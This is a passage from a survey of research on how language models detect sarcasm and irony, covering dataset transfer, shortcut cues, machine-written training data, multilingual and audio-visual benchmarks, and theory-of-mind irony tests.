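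These appear to be macro F1 scores, in which case a model that gave every text the same label would score 0.33. A model that scores 0.40 is therefore probably giving most texts the same label. It might still rank sarcastic texts above sincere ones, but need a different cut-off from the one it learned.

Training BERT on all the datasets together gave an average of 0.71. Jang and Frassinelli treat this as disappointing, because BERT scored higher on two of the datasets when trained on each separately. However, the separate models in the table average 0.67 on their own datasets (using only the replies for the conversations), or 0.72 if larger datasets count for more. So one model can apparently learn all four kinds of sarcasm about as well as four separate models can, though it has difficulty with kinds it hasn't seen.

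To find out what BERT had learned from each dataset, Jang and Frassinelli compared the words in sarcastic texts that only the model trained on the same dataset had recognised with the words in those that only the other models had recognised. The debate model's successes contained more anger and swearing. The television model's successes contained more words about family and achievement, perhaps because characters in *The Big Bang Theory* talk a lot about success. The typical words in the conversations were "ok" and "yes", along with exclamations such as "oh my god".

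Words about family look like a shortcut, since they reflect the subject of a show. Anger is harder to classify, because people in online debates often use sarcasm to attack each other. In the conversational corpus, Steve gives a watering can to a speaker who owns no plants, and the speaker answers, "Maybe I will use it as an outside shower." A model that has learned to rely on hostility to detect sarcasm will miss this reply, even if hostility was a good clue in the debates. Jang and Frassinelli attribute the poor transfer to real differences in style.

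Style can't be the whole explanation, because in Yi and colleagues' experiment with RoBERTa, changing the source lowered scores much more than changing the type of sarcasm. They found the same with BERT and MPNet, another encoder model. Across all three models, scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 when both training and test posts came from the debate sites, but from 0.30 to 0.65 when the platform changed or the tweets had a different kind of label.

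The lowest of those scores, 0.30 to 0.35, came from models trained on general debate sarcasm and tested on author-labelled tweets, of which only 14% were sarcastic. Labelling every tweet as not sarcastic would give a macro F1 of 0.46. The models probably labelled far too many tweets as sarcastic, which fits the idea that they had learned how common sarcasm was in the debates.

Poor transfer isn't inevitable, though. Haroon trained an encoder model on all of Sarcasm Corpus V2, and it scored 0.642 on the SemEval-2018 tweets, less than 0.05 below a model trained on those tweets. Yi and colleagues' models, each trained on only one part of the corpus, scored between 0.36 and 0.51 on tweets from the same competition. Haroon's larger and more varied training set may account for some of the difference.

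### Near-perfect scores and machine-written text

Recent generative models have come close to perfect scores on some tests. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026), the top 15 models on the leaderboard each recognised between 94% and 100% of the posts in a "hard-sarcasm" set. These figures measure recall, so a model could get 100% by calling every post sarcastic. But the same models had macro F1 scores of at least 0.959 on the benchmark's core posts, so they weren't labelling indiscriminately.

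Better models or clearer posts could explain scores like these. *LLMs in Sarcasm Detection?* (Mahato, Mishra and Ghosh, 2026) argues that, on benchmarks of machine-written text, models instead detect statistical traces of generated text and are "semantically blind" to the cues that irony depends on. The models it tested were almost perfectly accurate on such text but did no better than random guessing on human speech.

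Some of the evidence comes from hidden states, the long lists of numbers a model produces as it reads a text. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If a model represents sarcasm itself, the points for sarcastic texts should lie apart from those for sincere texts, whether a person or a machine wrote them. If the two groups separate only when the texts are machine-written, the model is probably responding to something other than sarcasm.

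Hidden states can also reveal other shortcuts. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (2026) found that the degree of overlap between internal representations reliably indicated harmful dependence on a shortcut. Penalising this overlap during training made models much more robust to misleading capital letters and shared words, but helped little with a label naming the speaker, for which the overlap was already close to zero.

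Mahato and colleagues also analysed entropy, which measures how unpredictable a text is. If each possible next word has probability p, the entropy at that point is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all the possible words. With four equally likely words, the entropy is 2 bits. If one word has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is only 0.24 bits. Language models tend to choose likely words, so their writing often has lower entropy than human writing. A detector could pick up that difference without working out what anybody meant.

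Neither kind of evidence shows by itself that a model uses the signal, because hidden states contain plenty of information that never affects the answer. Researchers can test for this with causal interventions, in which they change one feature in the text or the hidden states and leave the rest as it was. If removing the traces of machine writing changes the answer but removing the irony does not, the answer depends on the traces.

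The explanation is simplest if the sarcastic examples are machine-written and the sincere ones are human-written. If a machine wrote both, recognising machine writing wouldn't help a model tell them apart, so the shortcut would need another difference between the classes, such as more predictable wording in the sarcastic examples.

If a model detects machine-written sarcasm better than human sarcasm, that alone is weak evidence that it relies on a shortcut. Human remarks often depend on a situation that the text leaves out, while a language model asked for a sarcastic tweet may make the sarcasm obvious. Even a reader who understood sarcasm perfectly well would then do better on the machine-written tweets.

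*When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax* (2026) gives some support to this alternative. It found that sentiment classifiers were more accurate on AI paraphrases of human posts than on the originals, even though the meaning was the same. If an AI rewords positive and negative posts alike, its wording doesn't help a classifier tell them apart, so the paraphrases may have made the sentiment clearer. However, the experiment was about sentiment, and sarcasm may lose more than sentiment does when an AI rewords it.

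"Semantically blind" is also too strong a description of language models in general. In Gole and Miranskyy's tests on Reddit comments, where guessing would be right half the time, one GPT-4 model was 70% accurate without being shown any examples, and the best fine-tuned model reached about 83%. Because people wrote the comments, traces of machine writing can't have contributed to those scores, though other shortcuts may have, especially after fine-tuning.

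### Training on machine-written sarcasm

Majer and colleagues used machine-written sarcasm for training and human tweets for testing. They gave GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B one or three real tweets at a time and asked for new ones. Some prompts also included a definition of sarcasm or irony, a description of how people write on Twitter, or both. They then added increasing amounts of the new tweets to the training data for BERTweet, their best encoder model.

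Adding machine-written examples to the training set raised F1 by up to 10% for irony and 15% for sarcasm. The gains levelled off once these examples made up about half the set.

These are the largest gains, and the typical gain was smaller. BERTweet scored 0.70 on sarcasm with real data alone (standard deviation 0.07 over five runs). With as much synthetic data as there was original data, the best combination of model and prompt reached 0.754, and about half the combinations scored below 0.70. The irony result is based on only 20 ironic test tweets.

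Adding two examples to the prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's sarcasm score by 0.17, a larger gain than BERTweet got from the synthetic training data. But Llama's irony score fell from 0.68 to 0.64.

To see why the gains stopped, Majer and colleagues recorded how quickly and confidently BERTweet learned each training tweet. A larger share of the machine-written tweets than of the real ones were easy to learn. The machine-written tweets were also less varied, with more emotional tone and fewer words for things like certainty and causes. A model could use these differences as shortcuts.

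People had more trouble telling real tweets from synthetic ones. Twelve volunteers, nearly all computer scientists working on language, judged whether 280 ironic and sarcastic tweets were real or synthetic. They correctly identified 77% to 81% of the real tweets but only 51% to 54% of the synthetic ones. Overall they were right about 66% of the time, not much better than guessing, and they often disagreed with each other.

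The volunteers had sorted another 350 tweets into ironic, sarcastic and neutral before they knew that some tweets were synthetic. The next table shows how many of each kind they recognised as non-literal, meaning that they labelled them either ironic or sarcastic.

| Intended as | Real tweets, of 70 | Machine-written tweets, of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Irony | 44 | 42 |
| Sarcasm | 46 | 64 |

Volunteers recognised machine-written sarcasm much more easily than human-written sarcasm, presumably without relying on its entropy. Models may therefore seem to find it easier at least partly because the sarcasm is clearer. The volunteers showed no such difference for irony, perhaps because GPT-4o wrote the ironic tweets in this test and Llama wrote the sarcastic ones.

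### How far the two studies conflict

Mahato and colleagues tested models on machine-written text, while Majer and colleagues tested only on human tweets. Their results are compatible because a model might use a shortcut to get a perfect score on generated sarcasm and still learn something from generated examples that helps it with real ones.

Majer and colleagues generated ironic and sarcastic tweets but no neutral ones, so every machine-written tweet in the training data was an example of irony or sarcasm. BERTweet could therefore have learned the shortcut that Mahato and colleagues describe, treating machine-like wording as a sign of sarcasm. That would make the synthetic tweets easy to learn and would help explain why adding more of them soon stopped helping. The shortcut couldn't have raised the test score much, because people wrote all the test tweets.

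The two studies conflict only if Mahato and colleagues mean that generated sarcasm contains nothing useful except its statistical traces. In that case, adding it to the training data shouldn't have improved BERTweet's performance on real tweets. The improvement suggests that generated sarcasm shares some features with human sarcasm, although these could be stock phrases such as "I just love" followed by something unpleasant. The extra examples might also have made BERTweet more likely to label a tweet sarcastic, which can raise F1 on a balanced test even if the model gets no better at telling the two classes apart.

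A stricter experiment would use a language model to write both sarcastic and sincere tweets, and match the two sets for length and predictability. Recognising machine writing would then not help the tested models tell the sets apart. If their scores stayed close to perfect, they would have to be using something in the content. Testing the same models on human tweets, with enough context for readers to agree on which are sarcastic, would show whether this ability carries over to human writing.

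## Does detection hold up across languages, dialects and tone of voice?

Most models detect sarcasm less well outside standard American English, although the strongest ones do well on short stories in Slovene and Chinese. Some failures occur because a model was trained on too few examples of a language, and more examples can help with these. Other failures occur because the text leaves out the situation, which a local reader would know, or the tone of voice, which a listener would hear. More training examples can't supply that missing information.

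### Why sarcasm is local

Many non-literal remarks depend on set phrases. In PragMega, a collection of English stories written by psychologists, a mother calls her son's new girlfriend "100% polyester", meaning that her behaviour isn't natural. Brglez and Vintar (2025), in *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice*, had to replace this line when they adapted the stories into Slovene. In their version the girlfriend is "playing blind mice", a children's game, which suggests that she is insincere. The remark is a metaphor, but irony that relies on an idiom is just as hard to translate.

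Sarcasm also depends on what people expect. *Nek Minit* (Singh, Srirag and Joshi, 2025) suggests that speakers of Indian English may not recognise the sarcasm in "The sun is out and I am at work yay", presumably because sunshine is less of a treat in much of India. Politeness matters too. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) mentions an enthusiastic "Wonderful" that expresses reluctant acceptance. To notice the reluctance, a listener needs to know roughly how much enthusiasm is normally polite.

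Other remarks sound sarcastic only to readers who know the background. On a Turkish discussion site, someone wrote "I wish I could be in those children's shoes" under a title about a town's surprise for its children. Metin, Yılmaz and colleagues explain in *SarcasTürk* (2026) that the children had asked for a playground, but the town had put two benches in their schoolyard. Without that information, the comment looks sincere.

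### Australian, Indian and American English

Singh and colleagues tested two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.2 3B, on 150 sarcastic texts from each of three varieties of English. The models could label a text sarcastic and explain why, label it not sarcastic, or answer that more context was needed. Because every text was sarcastic, the accuracy scores measure recall.

| Share of sarcastic texts recognised | American | Australian | Indian |
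|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, plain prompt | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Gemma, told where the text is from | – | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Gemma, with web search | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Gemma, five-step prompt | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Llama, plain prompt | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Llama, five-step prompt | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Dialect may not explain the whole gap, since the American texts came from a different dataset and the Australian ones were more than twice as long on average. But adding five American examples to the prompt made Llama worse at the other varieties. Its score rose from 0.61 to 0.69 on American texts and fell from 0.55 to 0.35 on Australian texts.

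With the plain prompt, Gemma missed 61 of the Indian texts. It answered that it needed more context for 43 of them and labelled the other 18 not sarcastic. On the Australian texts, it asked for more context only 9 times but labelled 36 texts not sarcastic. Web search cut the requests for context on the Indian texts from 43 to 4, but the number of texts labelled not sarcastic stayed at 18 for the Indian set and 36 for the Australian set. So most of the Indian failures seem to come from missing knowledge, while on the Australian texts Gemma mostly did not detect the sarcasm.

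The five-step prompt fixed most errors of both sorts. It has the model work out the situation, separate sincere beliefs from pretended ones, draft an explanation of the sarcasm, check it and revise it. But asking the model to explain the sarcasm encourages it to find some, and the test contained no sincere texts to expose false alarms. The prompt did improve the explanations. On a scale of 0 to 5, GPT-4o rated Gemma's explanations of the Indian texts 2.6 on average with the plain prompt and 3.8 with the five-step one.

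### Hindi mixed with English

Many people in India speak Hinglish, which mixes Hindi and English in a single sentence, but labelled examples of Hinglish sarcasm are scarce. In *Small Wins Big*, Majumder and Sen (2026) created some by having Gemini 2.5 Pro translate English news headlines. For example, "Four consequences of a $15 minimum wage" became "$15 minimum wage के चार consequences".

One study trained DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on 18,760 English headlines and then fine-tuned it on 2,342 others, either in English or in Hinglish. It compared DistilBERT with four small open generative models run on the researchers' own hardware. The test set had 2,344 headlines, half of them labelled sarcastic.

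| Model | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Hinglish |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, zero-shot | 66.8% | 49.5% |
| Mistral, zero-shot | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| Gemma 3, zero-shot | 65.5% | 58.1% |
| Phi-4, zero-shot | 69.5% | 60.4% |
| DistilBERT, no fine-tuning after the first stage | – | 56.9% |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned on English | – | 64.5% |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned on Hinglish | – | 83.9% |

With a few examples in the prompt, the best generative model on Hinglish was Llama 3.1, at 62.3%.

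The English and Hinglish headlines have the same subjects, mostly American ones, so the generative models' lower scores on Hinglish come from the language or the translation rather than a lack of local knowledge. Two annotators found about 15% of a sample of translations unsatisfactory. DistilBERT's jump to 84% after fine-tuning on a couple of thousand Hinglish headlines suggests that it had mainly lacked Hinglish examples. Without any Hinglish fine-tuning, its accuracy on Hinglish fell from 71% to 63% as the English training set grew beyond about 5,000 headlines.

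The 84% is weak evidence of how well models detect sarcasm in Hinglish conversation, though. Every "sarcastic" headline comes from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, and nobody in India wrote any of them. All the other headlines come from HuffPost, so DistilBERT could have learned to tell the two outlets apart, much as Haroon's models apparently learned to recognise Reuters. The generative models had no chance to learn that difference. Some of the fine-tuned DistilBERT's "errors" are also defensible. For example, it missed "Visiting parents do their best to praise son's new apartment", an *Onion* headline that contains no sarcastic remark.

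### New datasets in Yorùbá and Turkish

Datasets of original writing avoid the translation problem, but they are small. *Yor-Sarc* has 436 texts, mostly from BBC News Yorùbá (65%) and Instagram (22%), and the rest from other social media and an online survey. All three annotators agreed on 83% of the texts. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two annotators, was 0.77, well above the agreement in most English sarcasm datasets.

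In almost all of the remaining 69 disagreements, the second annotator chose "sarcastic" and the third didn't. The second labelled 200 texts sarcastic and the third labelled 135, which is only possible if the second chose "sarcastic" in 67 of the 69 cases. *Yor-Sarc* prints a split of 42 to 27, which doesn't fit its own totals. The imbalance strongly supports the earlier finding that the annotators needed different amounts of evidence. *Yor-Sarc* includes no model scores, so how well models detect Yorùbá sarcasm is still unknown.

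SarcasTürk has 1,515 entries from Ekşi Sözlük, a Turkish site where users post under shared titles. In the first round, Metin and colleagues picked out 500 entries that seemed sarcastic. Four of them then labelled these entries, and all four agreed that 443 were sarcastic. They don't report a kappa, because it is misleading when nearly all the labels are the same. In the second round, they kept only entries on which two annotators agreed, and discarded any whose sarcasm depended entirely on outside events. The dataset therefore leans towards clear cases.

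To test whether context helps, they had GPT-4.1 write a 40- to 70-word summary for each title, based on sentences from the discussion. They then tested three generative models zero-shot and a fine-tuned BERTurk, a Turkish version of BERT, with and without the summaries.

| Model | Accuracy, entry only | Accuracy with summary | F1 on sincere entries, entry only | F1 on sincere entries with summary |
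|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| BERTurk, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The summaries helped every model except GPT-4.1, which mislabeled more of the sincere entries as sarcastic. After examining its errors, Metin and colleagues concluded that the model mistook the contrast between an encyclopedic summary and a casual, opinionated entry for irony. The other models' gains were modest, perhaps because the researchers had already removed many of the entries that most needed context.

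### The same stories in Slovene and Chinese

Brglez and Vintar's benchmark includes 50 irony stories from PragMega, adapted into Slovene with multiple-choice answers. With prompts in Slovene, GPT-5 chose the right meaning 96% of the time, compared with 94% for Gemma 3 27B, 85% for Llama 3.3 70B and 74% for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. GaMS-27B, an earlier Gemma model with extra training on Slovene, scored only 81%, so more training on a language doesn't guarantee a better understanding of irony in it.

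Brglez and Vintar warn that the models may have seen the English originals in training, or may in effect translate the stories back into English. So their results show that strong models can follow a familiar kind of irony in Slovene, but the irony Slovenes use with each other could be harder.

PILAPS tests this more directly. It includes PragMega stories in English and Chinese, plus questions about dialogue from one sitcom in each language, *The Big Bang Theory* and *My Own Swordsman*. The Chinese dialogue is original rather than translated. The models received only text, and the researchers turned off or minimised their built-in reasoning.

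| Accuracy on irony | English stories | English sitcom | Chinese stories | Chinese sitcom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97% | 95% | 96% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80% | 85% | 81% | 78% |
| Qwen3-32B | 77% | 50% | 76% | 85% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65% | 48% | 63% | 35% |
| Average of all eight models | 66% | 54% | 66% | 52% |
| Native speakers | – | 85% | – | 90% |

The average score dropped much more from stories to sitcoms than from English to Chinese. Across the whole benchmark, which also covers humour and metaphor, among other things, Llama and Gemini models averaged 66% in English and 56% in Chinese, while the Chinese-made models did slightly better in Chinese than in English. This pattern was weak in the irony stories.

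Gemini 3.5 Flash did better than the native speakers on both sitcoms, but each sitcom had only 20 irony questions, and the model's lead in Chinese was one question. It may also have seen the scripts, although Cao and colleagues changed the characters' names. On the Chinese sitcom, the weaker models chose the literal meaning in 76% of their errors, compared with 15% for native speakers, who mostly picked an answer that merely fitted the scene.

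### Television clips and their hidden clues

A transcript also leaves out the speaker's voice and face. The best-known datasets that include them are MUStARD and its successor MUStARD++, which consist of television clips. According to *MuVaC* (2026), MUStARD has 690 clips and MUStARD++ has 1,202, and half the clips in each are sarcastic. Each clip comes with the preceding dialogue, and *Beyond Isolated Utterances* (2026) notes that the sarcasm often depends on this dialogue. MUStARD++ adds labels for emotion and type of sarcasm.

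Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Information Bottleneck for Multimodal Fusion*, identified three clues in MUStARD++ that can give away the answer:

- Some characters are sarcastic far more often than others. A model that knows Sheldon of *The Big Bang Theory* is speaking can guess from that alone.
- Canned laughter often follows sarcastic lines and seldom follows sincere ones.
- Each clip has one label for the emotion a speaker shows and another for the emotion underneath. The two differ in 99% of sarcastic clips and 5% of the others, so a program that only compared these labels would be about 97% accurate.

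To remove these clues, Wang and colleagues made MUStARD++R. They deleted the character and emotion labels and cut each clip to run from the first word of the line to the last, which leaves out the laughter that follows. (Researchers can also limit the character problem by testing on speakers who don't appear in the training data.)

SpeechPrompt v2, a speech model, depended heavily on the laughter. Its F1 fell from 0.73 with laughter to 0.44 without it. Its other scores imply that it labeled no non-sarcastic clips as sarcastic in either version, but it caught 58% of the sarcastic clips with laughter and only 28% without.

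Most systems that combine words, sound and pictures lost only one to three points when the characters' names were removed. GPT-4o improved from 0.72 to 0.75 and Gemini 2.5 from 0.72 to 0.74, possibly because the names had caused errors. Both models' scores are F1 for the sarcastic class, where labelling every clip sarcastic would give 0.67. Without the names, GPT-4o still labelled roughly 40% of the sincere clips sarcastic.

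### Words, voice and face

Researchers disagree about which channel is most useful. The table shows F1 scores from three studies. Where a study tested several models on a channel, the table gives the best model's score. Comparisons within a row are more meaningful than comparisons down a column because the studies used different models and averaged F1 differently.

| Clips | Text | Audio | Video | All three |
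|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUStARD++R, English | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| MUStARD++, English | below 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| MuSaG, German | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.61 | – |

The first row comes from Wang and colleagues' system, where text, audio and video were almost equally good alone. Adding either audio or video to the text raised the score to 0.74. In the second row, from *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (2025), audio did best alone, and adding it to text helped much more than adding video did. On a Chinese corpus in the same study, audio alone scored 0.75, and adding text and video didn't improve the score. But a recording of speech also contains the words, so a good audio score doesn't show that a model used the tone of voice.

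In *MuSaG* (2025), which describes the German dataset, text gave by far the best results. Only Qwen2.5-Omni-7B did better from audio than from a transcript. Overall, the words seem to carry most of the information, and adding audio helps at least as much as adding video.

Audio detectors also have trouble outside scripted comedy. *ProSarc* describes one that compares moment-to-moment changes in a voice with its overall emotional tone. It scored 0.75 on MUStARD++ but only 0.63 on spontaneous speech and 0.66 on the German clips. More varied training data might narrow that gap, but 24% of the 50 clips the detector was least certain about required visual cues, which audio training can't provide.

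### How tone of voice misleads models

A model that receives the audio may still misinterpret it. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hear What They Expect*, tested two Qwen Omni models on MUStARD++ and on clips of Chinese stand-up comedy, after using software to reduce the laughter and noise. Adding audio to the transcript raised the average F1 by 1.0 to 6.8 points, depending on the model and language.

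Much of this came from labelling more clips sarcastic. For Qwen3-Omni in English, misses fell by 7.5% of all clips but false alarms rose by 9.8% of all clips, so accuracy must have dropped by about two points even though F1 rose by 2.7. In Chinese the two changes nearly cancelled out. The model's explanations for its false alarms typically described a contradiction between plain words and an expressive voice, much like the clash GPT-4.1 found between Turkish entries and their summaries.

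Chen and colleagues then measured what sarcasm sounds like in these clips. In English, sarcastic lines were louder at their peaks, lower in pitch and longer than sincere ones. In Chinese, sarcastic lines had longer pauses and more rises and falls in pitch. In both languages, the sincere lines that the models mistook for sarcasm sounded different from the sarcastic ones, with higher pitch and irregular pauses.

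To test whether these features caused the errors, the researchers took sincere clips that the models had classified correctly, raised the pitch by 8.8% and lengthened some pauses. The Qwen models then labelled 34% to 61% of the English clips and 19% to 41% of the Chinese ones sarcastic. Gemini 3 Flash mislabelled only 5% to 17% of clips after the same changes. Making the Qwen models' false alarms sound more like ordinary sincere clips corrected 30% to 56% of them.

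These failures differ from Gemma's requests for context on Indian texts because the models had the relevant sound but misinterpreted it. Chen and colleagues propose training on identical sentences spoken in different ways. Some of the altered clips might have fooled people too, since listeners in earlier experiments also rated speech as more sarcastic when its pitch changed and it lasted longer. The researchers checked the clips with speech-recognition and audio-quality software, which can't show how sarcastic a person would find them.

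## Do models pass the irony items in theory-of-mind tests?

The strongest models have passed the irony items in theory-of-mind tests since 2023, often scoring at least as well as the people who took the same tests. Researchers still disagree about whether this shows that the models have theory of mind.

### Why irony tests theory of mind

The Sally-Anne test, the best-known test of theory of mind, contains no irony. Sally puts a ball in her box and leaves, and Anne moves it to her own basket. The child taking the test has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is the box, because Sally doesn't know the ball has moved. Children can pass some versions from about the age of four, so psychologists need harder tests for older children and adults.

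Irony is harder because the listener has to work out both what the speaker believes and what she wants the other person to think. A listener who works out only what the speaker believes can't tell irony from a lie, as with Amy's remark after the opera. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) cites brain imaging which suggests that understanding irony relies on regions involved in standard theory-of-mind tests.

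### How an irony item works

An irony item has a short story, a closing remark and a question about what the speaker meant. Here is an invented one:

> Nadia goes away for two weeks and asks her flatmate Tom to water her plants. When she gets home, she finds the plants all brown and dry. She says to Tom, "You've taken such good care of them." Does Nadia believe what she said? What did she mean?

A good test also includes a version of each story in which the same remark is meant literally. Here, that version would make the plants green and full of new leaves, so that Nadia means what she says. A model can't get both versions right by reacting only to the wording of the remark, and a model that called every remark ironic would get only half the items right.

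### GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in 2023

The best-known comparison of models and people is by Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. They used five tests:

- The false belief test has stories like the one about Sally and Anne.
- The irony test has ironic remarks and sincere ones.
- The faux pas test has stories in which someone causes offence without meaning to.
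- The hinting test has indirect requests.
- The Strange Stories test asks why a character says or does something that isn't literally true.

In all, 1,907 people took part, including 250 in the five main tests (about 50 per test). Each model took every test 15 times, in a new chat each time.

Most of these tests had been in print for years, so the models could have memorised the answers. To guard against this, the researchers wrote new items for every test except irony, where they kept the original 12 stories because these came from an eye-tracking study and weren't publicly available. Each story had an ironic and a sincere version, and no session included both.

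The article reports how far each model's typical score was from that of the human participants. It labels these figures "Z", but they only make sense as differences in score. On the irony test, for example, differences of 17 and 42 percentage points equal two and five stories out of 12.

| Difference from people, in percentage points | Irony | Faux pas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | −40 |
| GPT-3.5 | −17 | −80 |
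| Llama 2 70B | −42 | +10 |

GPT-4 did significantly better than people on irony, even though the typical difference was zero. Presumably most people got full marks and a few made mistakes, while GPT-4 made hardly any. GPT-3.5 recognised every sincere remark but missed some ironic ones. Llama 2 was poor at telling the two apart and made mistakes on both.

GPT-3.5 also did better on irony later in a chat than at the start, even when the researchers shuffled the stories. Its score therefore depended partly on how many stories it had already seen.

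### Why GPT-4 failed the faux pas test

In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round and calls them horrible. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 identified that Jill would be hurt, but it usually answered that the story gave too little information to be sure what Lisa knew. Only 2 of 349 responses stated that the speaker did know.

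Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations: GPT-4 couldn't work out what the speaker knew, it thought of several possibilities but couldn't rank them, or it identified the most likely one but avoided committing to it. When they asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time, which supports the third explanation. They suggest that its caution came from training meant to stop it from making up facts.

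GPT-4's original answer is also defensible, since nothing in the story states what Lisa knew.

Llama 2's nearly perfect score on the same test was misleading. In a follow-up story, Michael, who wrote poetry at school, meets a former classmate at a reunion. If she asks "Do you still write poetry?", she obviously remembers him. If she asks where the bar is, there is no way to tell. People and GPT-4 were more likely to say she remembered him after the first question than after the second, but Llama 2 showed no clear difference. It had probably done well on the original test because the right answer was always that the speaker didn't know.

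### The referees' objections

Nature Human Behaviour also published its correspondence with the three referees, as *Peer Review Information*. One referee thought the experiments conclusively showed human-level theory of mind in GPT-4. Another agreed with GPT-4 that one faux pas story, about an uncle and an apple pie, was unclear. The researchers found that only 78% of people had given the expected answer to that story. They replaced it as the article's example with the story about the curtains, where 92% had.

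The remaining referee, an expert on theory of mind, still opposed publication after the researchers revised the article. The main objection was memorisation. A child who correctly multiplies 241 by 3,728 can probably multiply, but the same result shows very little if a machine's training text contains the answer 10,000 times. The referee thought the new false belief stories didn't solve this problem, because they followed the old pattern of someone moving an object while its owner was away.

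The referee also tried a story that breaks the pattern. Anna leaves her purse with Beth, who thinks about taking out their concert tickets but doesn't. After Anna comes back, Beth moves the tickets to another pocket. GPT-4 still answered that Anna would look in the original pocket.

The supplement to *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) reports tests of altered false belief stories on both models and people. People also failed two of the four alterations, one where the containers were transparent and one where the object was on top of a container instead of inside it. The researchers argued that a model's failure on such stories is therefore hard to interpret.

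The referee replied that people get multiplication questions wrong too, and that what matters is whether people and models make the same kinds of mistakes. The supplement partly supports the referee. In a third alteration, the person moving the object tells its owner, who believes it. People passed this version but GPT-4 failed it, although passing depends much more on understanding what the owner believes than on understanding the physical setting.

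Memorisation is less likely to explain the irony scores, because the stories weren't publicly available. But the researchers told the referees that irony was the only one of the five tests that psychologists hadn't validated. They also didn't try altered versions of it, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 would have scored as well with the kind of changes the referee wanted.

GPT-4's caution doesn't explain its scores very well either. The referee asked why a model too cautious for the faux pas test could still interpret hints, and the researchers answered that the hinting test invites speculation, while the faux pas test requires a definite answer. But the irony test also required a definite answer, yes or no, on whether the speaker believed the remark, and GPT-4 did well on it. The irony stories may leave less room for doubt.

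### Rewriting the stories

van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, did test rewritten stories about non-literal language. They used seven Strange Stories, which included a lie, a practical joke, a white lie and a sarcastic remark. Each had three versions: the original, one with changes to details such as names and objects, and a completely new story about the same kind of remark. The researchers asked 11 models whether what the character said was true and why the character said it. They also gave the original stories to 37 children aged seven and eight.

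*Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, a thesis by one of the researchers (van Dijk, 2025), also reports these results. GPT-4 had nearly perfect scores throughout. Rewriting the stories made almost no difference to the five largest models trained to follow instructions, but it sharply lowered the scores of two smaller ones. In the Sally-Anne test, however, even GPT-4 scored well below the children's average on completely new stories about what one character thinks another believes.

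van Duijn and colleagues suggest that models learn to handle non-literal language from books and online forums, which are full of irony and jokes. Text gives them less practice at working out who saw what. This is plausible, but the evidence about sarcasm itself is thin. Only one of the seven stories involved sarcasm, so each model saw three sarcastic remarks in total. The children also had to read the stories on a screen and type their answers, which probably lowered their scores.

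### The Budapest study

In *Language models achieve human-level sarcasm detection*, a 2025 study from Budapest, Tamás, Lengyel and Ligeti-Nagy used a larger set of stories and a newer model. They tested GPT-4 and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 56 base stories. Each story had a sarcastic version and a neutral version, both ending with the same remark. The two versions often differed by a single word, such as "slowly" instead of "quickly".

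The researchers made 448 tasks from these stories, eight per story. Some asked about the remark, and others checked whether the reader had understood the events, which helps to distinguish a failure to recognise sarcasm from, say, ignorance of the rules of a sport. Some questions were closed, with fixed answers such as yes or no, and others were open.

| Share of correct answers | GPT-4 | o3 | People |
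|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the events | 89.3% | 95.6% | 94.2% |
| Questions about sarcasm | 84.8% | 93.3% | 91.5% |

If half the tasks were about sarcasm, which fits the percentages, o3 got 15 of the 224 sarcasm tasks wrong and GPT-4 got 34 wrong. Both models and people did slightly worse on sarcasm than on the events in the stories. GPT-4's drop was the largest but still less than five points, so part of its trouble was with the stories themselves.

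Closed questions were harder than open ones. GPT-4 got 84.8% of the closed questions right and 89.3% of the open ones. These figures are the same as its scores for sarcasm and events respectively, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. Tamás and colleagues suggest that a fixed choice of answers pushes models towards the literal meaning.

The comparison with people is weak because there were few participants and none was a native speaker of English, though all were proficient. On stories about work, people got only 71% right, compared with GPT-4's 89%. The researchers write that they can't conclude that o3 is better than people at understanding sarcasm. They also don't report how often each model missed sarcasm and how often it mistook a neutral story for a sarcastic one, although the paired stories would make this easy to count.

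### Multiple-choice irony in PragMega

The PragMega stories also test irony, but with multiple-choice answers, and the wrong answers help to show why a model fails. In one story, a father whose children are fighting in the car says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." One wrong answer is the literal reading of his remark. Another, that he is enjoying the air conditioning, is based on the word "pleasant", and the last, about his wife's birthday, is unrelated to the story.

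Hu and colleagues compared seven models from 2022 or earlier with 374 people. The smallest models did no better than guessing. The largest did better, but they scored lowest on irony, humour and remarks that break Grice's maxims, all of which involve someone doing the opposite of what a listener expects.

Newer models have largely closed this gap, though GPT-4o needed prompts that explained a theory of conversation. They still have some trouble with other kinds of language. GPT-5 did very well on the Slovene irony stories, but Brglez and Vintar report that it averaged 81% across irony, metaphor and humour, compared with 85% for people.

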